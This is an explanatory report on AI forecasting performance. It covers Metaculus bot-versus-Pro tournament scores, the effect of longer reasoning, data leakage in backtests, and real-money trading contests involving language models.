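Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's entry and the superforecasters did significantly better without that correction. An uncorrected test is more appropriate for these two than for the others because earlier articles had already singled them out.

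*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint, goes further, claiming that two years of scaling have not changed how much information general-purpose models add to a liquid market's price. The preprint is a weak source, but Dominus's figures for the basic models are consistent with its claim. Cassi's system also runs searches and combines several models, so its score is little evidence of what scaling alone would achieve.

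### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which bots and a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 round, which had 99 shared questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts, then did the same for ten Pros. The Pros had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, which addresses part of Good Judgment's objection. The bots answered in the last hour and a half.

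For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. The bots score about −20 if they gave 41% to the actual outcome and the Pros gave it 50%.

| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
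| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following round, too close to zero to show which team was better (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team eventually stops helping. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer, presumably because the weak forecasters lowered its score.

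Bots have done even better in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, said he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But a cup has only about fifty questions, and as Hindustan Times notes, entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The rounds against the Pros are better evidence, and they show that bots are near parity with top human teams but not yet superhuman.

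*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes these systems' advantage mainly to how much they can read. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. It can do a week of human research in half an hour. Most of this work can be done in parallel, since many copies of a model can read different documents at the same time.

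### Whether longer reasoning helps

In the spring, Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots, with the two bots in each pair differing only in how much the model reasoned before answering. The version that reasoned more won in all eight pairs. With more reasoning, GPT-5.1's average score against the other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3, where zero is average. If extra reasoning made no difference, eight wins out of eight would happen once in 256 tries. The pairs answered the same questions, so their results aren't fully independent, but this is good evidence that longer reasoning improved forecasts.

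It therefore gives some support to the idea that prediction benefits from more serial steps, but it also shows that models can carry out those steps by writing text. GPT-5.2, the newest model, scored 8.6 with high reasoning, which wasn't the best result. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, reports that prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 called a model about 28 times per question, while the other bots did so about 7 times. Many of those calls were for research, criticism and averaging, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from longer chains of steps.

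### Why backtests mislead

Live tests are slow, so developers often ask a model to forecast events that are already over. A model trained on text from 2025 may remember that Nvidia's shares rose sharply in 2023, so any profit it makes by buying them in a simulated 2023 may come from memory. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that GPT-4o could recall many past values of stock indices and economic statistics accurately, and that telling it to ignore what happened after a given date didn't reliably work.

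Searching the web creates a second leak. A page with an old date may contain later updates, and a search engine may rank pages by what turned out to matter. The Metaculus review describes a 2024 system whose makers claimed it matched human forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 on 177 past questions. Halawi found that the result didn't hold on other questions. A later system, AIA Forecaster, narrowly beat the superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions, 0.108 to 0.111, and its makers found leaks in only 1.65% of search results. Its live test covered 64 markets, which they said was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

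A developer can avoid the first leak by testing only on events from after the model's training data ended, but that leaves a short history. The best of many strategies tried on the same few months will look better than it is, just as the top-scoring plan in a large search does.

### Trading with real money

In October 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. After 17 days, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up 22% and DeepSeek's model was up 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 came last. Over 17 days, a trader with an information ratio of 2 has an expected profit of only about 0.4 standard deviations, so even an excellent trader would often lose money. The contest was too short to rank the models reliably, although losing more than half the money in that time suggests poor control of risk.

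*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on managing simulated portfolios at live prices, both in US shares and on the prediction market Polymarket. Models that ranked high on a popular chatbot leaderboard didn't necessarily trade better, though 50 days is too short to establish skill.

The results from 2026 are more impressive but come from the traders themselves or from people who know them. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. Luck is a less convincing explanation for someone who already builds strong forecasting systems, though with enough people betting, some would succeed by chance. The company FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 on Kalshi between June and September. In Astral Codex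 Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander also mentions a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, but grants that this could be luck.

None of these was a controlled comparison with human traders. Small accounts on prediction markets can also profit from pricing errors that would disappear if anyone bet billions on them. So there is some evidence that language-model systems can beat particular markets, but none that they outperform the best human-run funds.

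According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times ran a smaller test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with precautions against leaks. The AI did about as well as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily, while Good Judgment's superforecasters did better. The Federal Reserve held only about 14 scheduled meetings in that period, and Good Judgment was reporting on its own forecasters.

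### How much is left to predict

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, leans toward the view that AI forecasters may soon stop improving because little remains that can be predicted. The study found that the markets' typical error was only 3% lower than that of simple statistical models for sports, and 6% lower for film revenues. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues deliberately keep matches hard to predict, and that the markets' gain in sports was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people.

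Governments and companies also need conditional forecasts, which the tournaments hardly test. A minister deciding on a tax, for example, wants to know what will happen to employment with the tax and without it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and is preparing a new test. Forecasts over several years are even harder to check, because a five-year forecast that a model makes in 2026 can't be scored until 2031.
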